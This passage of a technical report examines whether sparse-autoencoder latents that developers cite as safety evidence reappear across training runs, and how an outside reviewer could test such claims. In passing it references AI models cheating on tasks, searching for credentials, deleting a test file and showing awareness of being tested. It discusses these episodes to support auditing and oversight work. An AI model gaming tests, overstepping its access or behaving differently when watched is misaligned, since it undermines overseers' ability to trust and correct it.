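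The reviewer should therefore compare the two latents over a range of steering strengths in both directions, on several episodes, and record how often the model acted, whether it refused, and whether it considered the action. The reviewer should also ablate the latents, because steering can add far more of a feature than the model ever produces. Removing a latent's actual contribution tests whether the feature mattered in the episode as it happened.

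These effects also need a control. When Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it compared the results with those for vectors made from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. It doesn't mention a similar control for "unsafe and risky code". In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, dictionaries with frozen or restricted parts scored 0.73 on a benchmark for making targeted changes to a model's answers, and fully trained ones scored 0.72, so changing a model's behaviour with a latent doesn't show that training found a special direction.

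### When the claim is that nothing was active

A match can support a developer's claim that a concept was absent if the developer has a latent for that concept and reports that it stayed inactive. In the episode where Mythos Preview wrote an overly broad database search, features for cheating became active only after the answer had appeared. If a reviewer's dictionary of a different width has matching latents that are also inactive during the search and active afterwards, feature absorption is less likely to explain the inactivity.

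If the developer says that no latent for a concept exists, there is nothing to match, and a second dictionary that also lacks one adds little evidence, because both dictionaries can miss the same feature, especially if it is rare. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 features, some of them thousands of times more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

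Two dictionaries trained in the same way tend to miss the same rare features. If both lack a feature for the concept, their shared training method is a good explanation for the agreement, and the reviewer needs a different method, such as a linear probe for the concept.

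## What does a failure to match establish?

A developer's latent may fail to reappear in the reviewer's dictionary because it was an accident of the developer's training run, or because of the reviewer's data, training or matching rule. Some latents rarely reappear even when the two runs differ only in their seed. One failure to match is therefore weak evidence against a claim, and a series of failures is weaker evidence than it seems.

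### Six explanations and how to tell them apart

| Explanation | Observation that points to it |
| --- | --- |
| Training was too short | The reviewer's own dictionaries barely match one another, and they match better after more training |
| The matching rule was too strict | The closest latent just fails the threshold but fires on the same tokens and has the same effect |
| The data lacked the feature | The feature is rare in the reviewer's text, and a latent for it appears once the reviewer adds examples |
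| Splitting or absorption | Several of the reviewer's latents take turns firing where the developer's latent fires |
| Other directions in the same subspace | A few latents together reproduce the developer's direction, but they divide the subspace differently under each seed |
| The latent was an artefact | The other explanations fail, and comparable latents from the developer's dictionary do reappear |

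It makes sense to check the training first, because a poorly trained dictionary will miss most features. A low reconstruction error isn't enough to show that a dictionary is well trained. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained dictionaries on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the similarity between TopK dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Restarting dead latents raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level that dictionaries reached without restarts, so an early peak in agreement is not a reason to stop training.

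More training may not help if the type of autoencoder is unsuitable. In one test, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 equally common features and gave each dictionary the correct width and the correct average number of active latents. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A reviewer who used BatchTopK on these data would have missed almost every real feature, so a second type of autoencoder is worth trying before blaming the developer's latent.

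Whether a latent counts as reappearing in another dictionary can depend on whether the matching rule requires only a similar response or also further tests. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained four dictionaries with different seeds on a model that processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. One latent responded to bright events with few noise-prone pulses. All four dictionaries had a latent with a similar response, but in only three did it pass the full set of tests, which included comparing events with similar brightness and pulse counts. Another latent responded to events made up mostly of noise-prone pulses. Latents with a similar response appeared under other seeds, but only the one in the reference dictionary passed the full set of tests.

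Missing data are easier to diagnose because the reviewer can count examples. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes such a failure with a collection of bird photographs. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and the dictionary didn't learn a latent for that property. None of the four images retrieved for the concept showed purple underparts.

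To check for splitting or absorption, the reviewer can list which of their own latents fire on the tokens where the developer's latent fires. This is useful even when the dictionaries have the same width, because in one of the four neutrino dictionaries, two latents shared a role that a single latent had in the others. But absorption is probably not the main reason latents fail to match between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse when dictionaries are sparser or train for longer, while the overlap between seeds improves in both cases.

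Stitching, the method that Leask and colleagues used to compare dictionaries of different widths, can narrow down the remaining explanations. The reviewer adds the developer's latent to their own dictionary and measures the reconstruction error again. Suppose that the reviewer's reconstruction of some token is off by a vector e, and that the developer's latent has the value a and a decoder vector d of length one. Adding the latent changes the squared error by

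‖e − ad‖² − ‖e‖² = a² − 2a(d · e)

The squared error falls if d · e is greater than a/2, that is, if the reconstruction lacked more than half of what the latent adds. With a = 2, the squared error falls by 2.4 when d · e = 1.6 and rises by 2.8 when d · e = 0.3.

If the error decreases on most tokens where the latent fires, this suggests that the failure to match comes from the reviewer's data, training or dictionary width. If the error increases, the failure is consistent with splitting, absorption, an overly strict matching rule or a different choice of directions, because other latents already supply the information.

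A rising error is also consistent with the developer's latent being an artefact. The latent helped to reconstruct real activations, even if its direction has no special role in the model, and the reviewer's dictionary may reconstruct the same activations in another way. To settle this, the reviewer would need the steering test described earlier, which compares the developer's direction with others in the same subspace.

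### What several misses in a row show

If a latent has reappearance probability p, the chance that n independent retrainings all fail to match it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.75, the probability of five misses in five retrainings is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. For p = 0.3, it is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A reviewer who knew only that Gerasimov and colleagues found an average of 0.75 might treat five misses as a one-in-a-thousand event and reject the developer's claim.

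That would be a mistake, because 0.75 is an average over latents with very different probabilities. In those GPT-2 dictionaries, about 10% of latents were unstable, 52% were stable and 38% were in between. If the three groups reappeared with probabilities of 0.02, 0.99 and 0.61, the overall average would still be 0.75, but about 9% of all latents would have no match in any of five retrainings. That is roughly a hundred times the share expected if every latent had a probability of 0.75.

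We can also calculate which group a latent probably belongs to after a number of misses and no matches:

| Misses | Unstable | In between | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| 1 | 39% | 59% | 2% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% |

Stability varies widely within the real middle group, so a few of its less stable members would remain plausible candidates after more misses than the table suggests. Even so, after five misses the reviewer can be fairly sure that the latent seldom reappears.

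An unstable latent can still represent something real. Unstable latents in GPT-2 tended to lie in the same region of activation space under every seed, and Paulo and Belrose found unmatched latents with accurate explanations. In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary only from latents whose probability of reappearing was at least about 0.3, then trained it briefly. Some of the latents moved towards directions that reappear less often. The researchers take this as a sign that such directions can help with reconstruction, although it doesn't show that the model itself uses them.

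### How a match and a miss change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the result. Let R be the hypothesis that the latent reflects something in the model, and A the hypothesis that it is an artefact of one training run. Then

P(R | result) / P(A | result) = [P(R) / P(A)] × [P(result | R) / P(result | A)]

Suppose the reviewer starts with even odds that the feature is real and gives an artefact a 2% chance of having a match, perhaps because the two training methods share a bias. If real features reappear with probability 0.75, a match multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.02 = 37.5, which raises the probability that the feature is real from 50% to 97%. A miss multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.98 = 0.26, which lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

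The table gives the probability of R under four assumptions about how often real features reappear. Each row starts from 50%.

| Reappearance of real features | One match | One miss | Five misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at 0.75 | 97% | 20% | 0.1% |
| All at 0.3 | 94% | 42% | 16% |
| 10% at 0.02, 38% at 0.61, 52% at 0.99 | 97% | 20% | 9% |
| 60% at 0.02, 40% at 0.75 | 94% | 41% | 38% |

A match is strong evidence in every row, but the value of a miss depends heavily on the assumption. If all real features reappeared with probability 0.75, five misses would nearly rule out R. With the GPT-2 mixture, which has almost the same average, R would still have a probability of 9% after five misses, and even a hundred would barely lower it further. By then the only real features left to consider are the unstable ones, and this calculation gives them the same 2% chance of a match as an artefact.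 Another miss is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses and doesn't change the odds.

The third row assumes that real features have the same mixture of probabilities as latents in general. Nobody has measured this, because it would require knowing which latents are real. If every unstable latent were an artefact, real features would almost never miss five times, and five misses would come close to refuting the claim. The evidence that unstable latents contain reproducible structure makes it unlikely that all of them are artefacts, but the proportion that are is unknown.

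### Why a developer's chosen feature may not be average

A feature that matters for safety may be active in only a few transcripts out of thousands, and in the seed experiments rare latents had worse matches on average. The reviewer's text will also often differ from the developer's. Match rates fell below 30% in the GPT-2 comparisons when the text differed, so the second row of the table is probably more realistic than the first for a reviewer who can't use the developer's data. If most rare safety features are unstable, as in the fourth row, the probability of R is still 38% after five misses.

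A failure to match can also result from how the developer found the latent. Someone who searches thousands of latents for the best fit to "strategic manipulation" will tend to pick one that fits unusually well, partly by luck. Its counterparts in other dictionaries will usually fit less well, and some will fail a test that the original passed. This may partly explain why the noise latent in the neutrino model passed only in the reference dictionary. The researchers tested it on new events, which guards against luck in the choice of events but not in the training run.

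Other kinds of selection make a published latent more likely to reappear. Developers like to report latents with clear explanations and high activations, and both properties are more common among stable latents. So it is hard to say whether a published safety feature is more or less likely to reappear than an average latent. A better estimate would be the reappearance rate of latents that fire about as often as the disputed one and respond to similar things.

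### Predicting stability from one training run

Lim and colleagues offer a way to make this estimate for a particular latent. Their method predicts whether a latent is stable from six statistics, all of which come from the one dictionary that contains it:

- how often the latent fires
- its average value when it fires
- neighbour crowding, the average cosine between its decoder vector and the ten nearest decoder vectors in the same dictionary
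- how much the reconstruction error rises, on tokens where it fires, if it is set to zero
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias.

A logistic regression, a simple classifier, had an AUROC of 0.869 when trained on these statistics for TopK dictionaries with k = 64 on Pythia 70M. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would give 0.5. Firing frequency alone gave 0.610, and crowding alone gave 0.816.

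Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, which surprised the researchers. They had expected runs to agree on isolated directions and differ more in crowded regions, where there is more room for different solutions. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts, so every run learns many latents for them. Another possible explanation is that accidental matches are more likely in crowded regions, but the activation correlations described earlier count against this.

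The classifier needs examples of stable and unstable latents, so someone first has to train dictionaries with several seeds. Lim and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on Pythia 70M would work on other models:

| Model | Classifier from Pythia 70M | Classifier trained on the same model | Frequency alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
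| GPT-2 | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

These results for the transferred classifier use statistics rescaled to each new model's own averages and spreads. Rescaling made almost no difference within the Pythia family, but it was essential for GPT-2, where the AUROC without it was 0.414, worse than guessing. Without rescaling, the effect on reconstruction error dominated the score because it varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia 70M.

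The classifier also transferred poorly between training lengths. A version fitted to dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on dictionaries trained on a billion. The tests left out very rare latents and those that matched in only one of the two other dictionaries, and a rare safety feature might belong to either group. Nobody has tested the method on a frontier model or on dictionaries trained on different text.

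The reviewer would need the developer's whole dictionary to calculate crowding. If the developer has published only a label, the reviewer can only make a rougher prediction from the label's wording, like the one GPT-5 made for GPT-2 latents.

A miss is more informative when the reviewer can predict how likely the latent was to reappear. Under the earlier assumptions, a single miss lowers the probability of R from 50% to 5% if similar latents reappear 95% of the time, but only to 45% if they reappear 20% of the time. The classifier's raw score can't be read as this percentage because Lim and colleagues gave stable and unstable latents equal total weight in training. The reviewer would have to check how often latents with a given score reappeared.

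The reviewer should also look at other latents from the developer's dictionary with equally high scores. If most of them are also missing from the reviewer's dictionary, the problem probably lies in the reviewer's data or training. If nearly all of them reappear and only the disputed latent is missing, its absence is much harder to dismiss.

### Claims that don't depend on one latent

Sometimes a developer uses a latent to support a broader claim about the model, and that claim can be true even if the latent never reappears. *PhysSAE* presents such a case. It examines small networks trained to solve six physics problems, with three networks per problem and three dictionaries per network. The dictionaries hardly agreed, with average cosines between 0.33 and 0.37 for matched latents and only 1% to 2% of pairs above 0.7.

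For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of a temperature curve, the researchers removed the latent that tracked it best and measured where the network's output changed. In the networks for the heat equation, on average, 80% of the change fell within 16.5% of the area studied. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which activations vary most, the figure was 70%. *PhysSAE* reports that this concentration was stable across networks and concludes that it is a property of the networks' representations, not of any particular dictionary.

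The conclusion goes further than the evidence because the stability figure compares separately trained networks, while the claim requires a comparison between dictionaries for the same network. *PhysSAE* uses only the first of each network's three dictionaries to choose and remove latents. It also puts the spread between networks below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but its main results list spreads from 0.11 to 0.33. The larger figures may include differences between physical quantities, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

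A more basic problem is that the method itself may produce the result. The output of these networks is a linear function of the layer in question. When the output is a single number, as in five of the six problems, removing a latent changes the output at each point in exact proportion to the latent's activation there. Any latent that is inactive over most of the area will therefore have a concentrated effect, whatever it represents, and the sparsity penalty pushes latents to be inactive.

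The controls don't resolve this. By the paper's definition, a negative score means the chosen latent had a more concentrated effect than similar latents unrelated to the quantity, but the discussion treats positive scores as successes. The average score was slightly negative for two problems and positive for the other four.

Short training may also explain much of the disagreement between the dictionaries. With 16,000 training examples, batches of 8,192 and 600 epochs, each dictionary received only about 1,200 updates. Among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the one nearest to a given feature would have a cosine of about 0.27 with it, so the matches were not far above chance.

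The neutrino model is a better example, because Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues repeated their interventions with all four dictionaries. They claimed that the part of the model that estimates a neutrino's direction barely uses the latents for clean and noisy events. Replacing all the activations at that layer with their average shifted the estimate by 56°. Removing the latent for bright, clean events raised the error by only 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated latents that fired about as often. Removing its counterparts in the dictionaries trained with other seeds had equally small effects.

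They also removed whole groups of latents whose activity rose or fell with the share of noisy pulses. Removing the group for noisy events had no real effect in any of the four dictionaries, although the individual noise latent had passed its tests in only one. Removing the group for clean events also had no real effect in three dictionaries. In the fourth, it shifted the output by about 10° because the group happened to include a latent essential for reconstruction. So the broader claim mostly held up, even in dictionaries where the individual noise latent had not passed its tests.

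A reviewer who can't match the "unsafe and risky code" latent could test whether other latents for risky actions affect the model's search for credentials. Finding no effect from one replacement latent wouldn't refute the broader claim. Bhalla and colleagues argue that when a latent covers only a small part of a curved surface, steering with it alone can push the activations off the surface and have little useful effect. Steering with a group of related latents would be a fairer test.

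### When the developer says a feature is missing

If the developer claims that the model lacks a feature, a single good example of that feature in the reviewer's dictionary can be enough to refute the claim. A suggestive label isn't enough support for the example. The latent should also pass the kind of label test described earlier and reappear in another of the reviewer's dictionaries, which makes it unlikely to be an accident of one run.

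Whether the discovery refutes the developer's claim depends on how the claim was worded. If the developer said only that its own dictionary had no latent for grader awareness, finding one in the reviewer's dictionary doesn't contradict the claim, but it would contradict a claim that the model has no such representation. To refute a claim that the model wasn't thinking about a grader when it deleted the test file, the reviewer would also have to show that the latent was active during that episode.

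Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a dictionary has a 10% chance of containing a usable latent for a concept that the model does represent. A search that finds nothing then multiplies the odds that the model represents the concept by 0.9, lowering a 50% probability to 47%. If the chance were 80%, the same result would lower the probability to 17%. For a rare concept, the chance may be closer to 10% than to 80%, since the autoencoders recovered few of the rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

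A reviewer can estimate how likely the dictionary was to have a latent for the disputed concept, if the model knows it, by searching for other concepts that are about as rare and that the model clearly knows. If the dictionary has latents for 18 out of 20 of these, its lack of one for the disputed concept is fairly good evidence against the developer's claim, but if it has latents for only two, the lack is almost no evidence. Searching more dictionaries helps less than multiplying their odds of missing the concept would suggest, because they tend to share the same gaps.

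Failing to find a feature in one layer doesn't show that the whole model lacks it, even if the dictionary reconstructs that layer well. The main neutrino dictionary explained 99.4% of the variance in the model's final layer, yet none of its latents passed the tests for an event's depth in the detector. A smaller dictionary trained on the second layer had a latent that identified depth with an AUROC of 0.986.

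The same layer can also contain information that has no latent of its own. No single latent in the final layer passed the tests for whether an event was elongated or compact, but linear probes explained between 46% and 65% of the variation in measures of shape. Another probe predicted large errors in the model's direction estimate with an AUROC of 0.925, although no latent predicted them well enough to pass.

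A linear probe is a stronger test of whether a layer lacks a named concept than another dictionary is. The probe can combine all of the layer's activations, and the reviewer can train it on as many examples of the concept as they can collect. A successful probe would refute a claim that the layer contains no information about the concept, but the developer could still be right that the model doesn't use that information.

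## Can better training methods make dictionaries reproducible enough for a review?

Several recent training methods make dictionaries from different seeds match more closely, but on real activations the gains over the best existing autoencoders are often small. Some methods achieve these gains by discarding latents or by starting every run from the same starting point. Almost all the tests compare runs on the same data in small models, so they provide little evidence of how closely a developer's dictionary would match a reviewer's.

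### Searching for each token's latent values

Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which Choi and colleagues published in October 2026, is the encoder-free method described earlier. For each token, it searches for the latent values that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. It keeps the latents the search selected, recalculates their values without the L1 penalty, and then updates the decoder. A second penalty discourages latents that fire on the same token from pointing in similar directions.

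The tests covered GPT-2, Pythia 160M and the vision models CLIP and DINOv2, with 3,072 to 12,288 latents. The decoder vectors agreed only slightly more between seeds than those of the best of six other autoencoder types. The gain was larger for the latents' values, which had an average correlation of 0.78 between seeds, 13% above the best alternative. A claim about when a feature was active depends on these values. Reconstruction was about as good as with the other types.

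The experiments also suggest that a dictionary can inflate its consistency score by learning the same direction many times. When the researchers used only the per-token search on CLIP, the average decoder cosine was 0.84, but 9,270 of the 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. The full method left one near-copy, and the cosine fell to 0.78.

ConSDL also tends to learn narrower latents than older methods do. One latent in a ReLU dictionary for CLIP responded to beer bottles and related objects. Five ConSDL latents with a cosine above 0.7 to it responded to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Their cosines with one another were about 0.5. For five latents with those cosines, the formula given earlier for parent and child latents predicts a cosine of 0.77 with the parent. A reviewer who used ConSDL to check a developer's ReLU latent might therefore find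 several matches, each covering only part of the original feature.

Searching for values token by token makes training slower than using an encoder. Choi and colleagues didn't test the method on models with billions of parameters.

### Constraining the weights

A latent's encoder vector v and decoder vector u can point in quite different directions, because ordinary training doesn't tie them together. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found that the product v · u falls into two clusters in standard dictionaries, one near 1 and one near 0. Latents near 0 tended to be harder to interpret. Their method makes the product exactly 1 for every latent. It trains a free vector w and calculates the encoder vector from it:

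v = w + [(1 − w · u) / ‖u‖²] u

For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 0), then w · u = 0.6 and v = (1.24, 0.32), so v · u = 1. If a token's activations equal a times u, the encoder's score before the bias is a, which is the value needed to rebuild them.

In ReLU dictionaries with 4,096 latents, the constraint reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost zero and generally improved reconstruction. In dictionaries with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, it also brought the decoder vectors from different seeds closer together throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung show this last result only as a graph, so the gain is hard to compare with those of other methods.

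The constraint can't resolve the ambiguity in the earlier plane example, because both dictionaries satisfy it if each encoder vector equals its decoder vector. Some of the gain may come from having fewer dead latents, which tend to match poorly. Aligned training also makes v · u useless as a warning sign. In ordinary dictionaries for a Pythia model, v · u had a correlation of 0.65 with a latent's similarity to its closest counterpart in a larger dictionary. After aligned training, it is 1 for every latent, whether or not the latent would reappear.

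Jedryszek and Crook instead add a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Because their decoder vectors have a fixed length, the penalty acts only on the encoder. They tested it on TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents for Pythia 70M. Under the strict matching rule, the share of live latents that reappeared rose from under 2% to about 35%.

With the penalty, however, the number of live latents at k = 40 fell from 16,384 to 1,699. About 600 latents reappeared with the penalty, compared with at most about 330 without it. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from reaching a more suitable dictionary size, but they didn't train an ordinary dictionary with about 1,700 latents to test this.

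Their starting point was also unusually poor. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of live latents had a decoder neighbour with similarity above 0.7 in another seed's dictionary, and the penalty raised this to about 50%. With no such penalty, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents in Pythia 70M had matches in both of two other runs. They used half as many latents, so a sensible width and enough training may work as well as the new method.

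The penalty also appeared to make steering more effective. A language model judged 13.0% of steered outputs successful, up from 6.3%. But the 13.0% covers only latents with a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised dictionary had none. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 8%. Losing about 90% of the latents is a more serious problem for a safety review, because the developer's feature might be among them.

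### Ordering and separating the latents

*Enforcing Orderedness*, which Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, makes the order of the latents part of the training objective. The dictionary has to reconstruct activations using only its first latent, then its first two, and so on:

loss = Σ p(ℓ) ‖h − ĥ(ℓ)‖²

Here ĥ(ℓ) is the reconstruction from the first ℓ latents, and p(ℓ) is the weight on that length. The most useful latents therefore end up at the front. The method extends the Matryoshka autoencoder, which does the same with a few large groups of latents.

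On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordering raised the average cosine between seeds from 0.57 to 0.66, and with the true features from 0.48 to 0.81. Results on real models were weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the early latents agreed better between seeds than those of one Matryoshka variant. This advantage disappeared once the comparison included somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents, and average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. On Pythia 70M, the advantage disappeared after about 128 latents. Reconstruction on Gemma was also slightly worse.

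This is a bad trade-off for a reviewer. A latent for getting around a security check would fire rarely and contribute little to average reconstruction, so it would probably come late in the order, where agreement is weakest. A fixed order also adds little by itself, since any matching rule can find a latent anywhere in the list.

Nelson and colleagues' identifiable autoencoder (May 2026) changes TopK in two ways. It lets latents take negative values and keeps the k values that are largest in magnitude. It also penalises similarity between latents that are likely to fire together, so that different combinations of latents produce clearly different activations. The table shows the effect of each change in dictionaries with 4,096 latents and k = 40. Overlap measures agreement about which latents are active.

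| Model | Method | Reconstruction error | Decoder cosine between seeds | Overlap of active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia 160M | With negative values | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia 160M | With negative values and penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | With negative values | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
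| DINOv2 | With negative values and penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |

Negative values accounted for all of the gain in decoder cosine but raised reconstruction error by 7% to 8%. Adding the penalty lowered the cosine in both models and improved overlap only in DINOv2. The version with a five-step encoder had the lowest error, but its dictionaries agreed less between seeds than those from plain TopK.

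Negative values also let one latent represent two opposite properties, such as confidence and doubt, so a developer's report that the latent was "active" means little without the sign.

### Pooling latents that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined the results of several ordinary runs. They pooled decoder vectors from TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, leaving out any vector that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool. They then used the 16,384 vectors that recurred most often to initialize a new dictionary, which they trained on about 2 million more tokens.

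The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, had far fewer unstable latents, and needed only a modest number of source dictionaries. The average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while scores on two tests of targeted changes fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. Giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little also reduced instability, but it made reconstruction much worse.

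Pooling therefore probably offers the best balance of stability and reconstruction among these methods, if there is enough compute for the extra runs. But it achieves this partly by selecting latents that recur across runs. A rare latent that reappears in only one run out of 20 will not make the final dictionary, even if it represents something real.

A reviewer looking for a particular feature might do better to keep the whole pool. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.3 has a 97% chance of turning up in at least one of ten new dictionaries. If the probability is 0.02, the chance is only 18%, the same as for an artefact with a 2% chance of an accidental match in each run.

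### The archetypal autoencoder

In 2025, Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed the archetypal autoencoder, which ties latents directly to the data. It sorts activations into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm, and uses the cluster centres c₁, c₂ and so on as fixed reference points. Every decoder vector has to be a weighted average of these centres:

dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cⱼ, where wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1

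A relaxed version lets each vector move a limited distance from its average. Anchoring latents to real data was meant to make them differ less between runs, and the trained dictionaries did agree with each other more than ordinary ones do.

In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung argued that this agreement came from the starting point. Each decoder vector starts exactly on a cluster centre, and k-means gave every run the same centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. The runs still differed in data order and in their encoders' starting weights. The original result therefore shows that the dictionaries can agree despite those differences, but not that different starting dictionaries lead to the same one.

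Brzozowski and Chung call agreement at the end of training "stability" and convergence from different starting points "stabilization". Only convergence shows that the data cause separate runs to move towards the same directions. To measure it, they tracked the distance between two dictionaries throughout training. For each latent, they calculated one minus its cosine similarity with the nearest latent in the other dictionary, then averaged the results. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Pythia 160M, using 50 million tokens.

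With random starting weights, the distance between ordinary TopK dictionaries fell to about 0.17. The distance between archetypal dictionaries started at zero with the usual starting weights and stayed there. With random starting weights, it fell from 0.88, roughly what chance would produce, to only 0.35. The constraint seemed to slow convergence, even though both runs still used the same cluster centres.

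A second experiment separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of the starting point. Its distances use one-to-one matching, so they aren't directly comparable with those above.

| Method | Starting decoder | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia distance | Pythia explained variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
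| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Ordinary TopK dictionaries that started from the cluster centres agreed with each other more closely than archetypal ones did, and they reconstructed the activations better. In this experiment, the archetypal dictionaries started at a distance of zero from each other, and training moved them apart. Their large loss of explained variance on Pythia is also consistent with the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, who couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal autoencoders on text.

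Brzozowski and Chung raise another problem with the original scores. The archetypal paper reports standardising the activations, which would remove their shared average, but neither the public notebook nor the accompanying software does this. Without this step, the cluster centres for DINOv2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with one another, so even unrelated latents would have looked similar.

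The critique is convincing about what the original comparison could show, since that follows from the comparison's design. Its finding that the constraint slows convergence is less well supported, because the vision test used only images of rabbits and the language tests used only one layer of one small model. Brzozowski and Chung didn't try other settings, and they acknowledge that longer training could change the ranking. Archetypal latents may be useful for other reasons, such as being easier to relate to actual examples.

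If a reviewer used the developer's cluster centres, the two dictionaries would agree, but much of that agreement would come from the shared starting point. Calculating new centres from different text would make the test more independent, but it would also remove the shared centres that produced the high scores.

### Matches between runs that share a seed

The same problem affects any collection of dictionaries that started from one seed. Paulo and Belrose reported that Gemma Scope is such a collection. Its dictionaries of the same shape would have started with the same random weights, so a match between two of them is weaker evidence than a match between independent runs.

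Wang and colleagues trained ordered dictionaries for Pythia 70M on two text collections, the Pile and Dolma. When the two runs used the same random seed, the average cosine between the dictionaries was about 0.8 and their latents were in nearly the same order. With different seeds, both measures were lower. They suspect that the latents late in the order had hardly moved from their starting positions, and comparisons with the starting weights support this. This suggests that much of the agreement came from the shared random starting weights rather than from anything the two text collections had in common.

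A developer who cites agreement between its own runs as evidence should therefore report how far apart the decoder vectors were at the start and end of training.

### Is consistency the right goal?

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They argue that reconstruction can't identify the best k by itself, because it always improves as k increases, and that people who reuse a published dictionary need to know how much its latents depend on the seed. Measuring consistency is practical for small models. Two or three runs usually give a good estimate, and matching two Gemma dictionaries with 65,536 latents each took a few hours on an ordinary processor. For a one-off analysis, Song and colleagues accept that longer training may be a better use of the budget, but they would want researchers to list the missing measurement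 as a limitation.

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one of several useful ways to break down a model's activations. On this view, a second dictionary with different latents doesn't show that the first was wrong, and forcing the two to agree could hide useful alternatives.

Both views are compatible with measuring consistency, but they differ over whether a good dictionary has to score highly. The answer depends on what the developer wants to claim. A latent that merely helped staff find suspicious transcripts was useful even if no other training run would produce it. But if the developer claims that the model itself has a feature for deception, the latent has to be more than one of many equally good descriptions.

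Song and colleagues recognise that treating consistency as a target could also lead people to overlook rare features that matter, because common patterns are easier to learn consistently. Weight regularisation and pooling show how this could happen, since both improve average consistency partly by removing latents that don't recur.

### Agreement without truth

A training constraint helps only if it favours the features the model uses. Otherwise, every run can produce the same wrong dictionary. In the plane example, suppose the model's true features lie at 60°, 180° and 300°, but the training method requires one latent to point at exactly 0°. Every seed would then produce latents at 0°, 120° and 240°. The dictionaries would match perfectly and reconstruct every activation, but none would contain a true feature.

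Real activations don't come with a list of true features, so researchers use artificial data to test whether dictionaries that agree with one another have found the true features. Choi and colleagues found that, across methods and settings, more consistent dictionaries tended to be more accurate. Agreement between decoder vectors from different seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and for the latents' values the correlation was 0.99. Individual methods can still depart from this pattern. In the artificial test by Wang and colleagues, ordinary dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true features, so some of what they agreed on was wrong.

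*SynthSAEBench* provides a harder test of the same kind. It generates large artificial datasets in which features are correlated, form hierarchies and overlap in superposition, and it records which features are present in every example. On this benchmark, autoencoders that use matching pursuit in place of a simple encoder improved their reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features.

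Choi and colleagues found that, on real activations, matching-pursuit dictionaries from different seeds agreed almost as well as ConSDL's in their decoder vectors but much less well in their latent values. Someone who looked only at reconstruction and decoder cosines would have rated matching-pursuit dictionaries among the best.

*SynthSAEBench* is most useful for ruling methods out. Its data consist of sparse sums of fixed directions, the structure sparse autoencoders are designed to recover, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is less conclusive, because real models may represent some concepts as curves or surfaces. ConSDL's near-perfect recovery on artificial data may not carry over to real models either. Choi and colleagues made some features in that data much more common than others, but each appeared independently of the rest. In a real model, features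 for deception, secrecy and planning would often appear together, which makes them harder to separate.

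## How would a reviewer carry out the test, and what access would it take?

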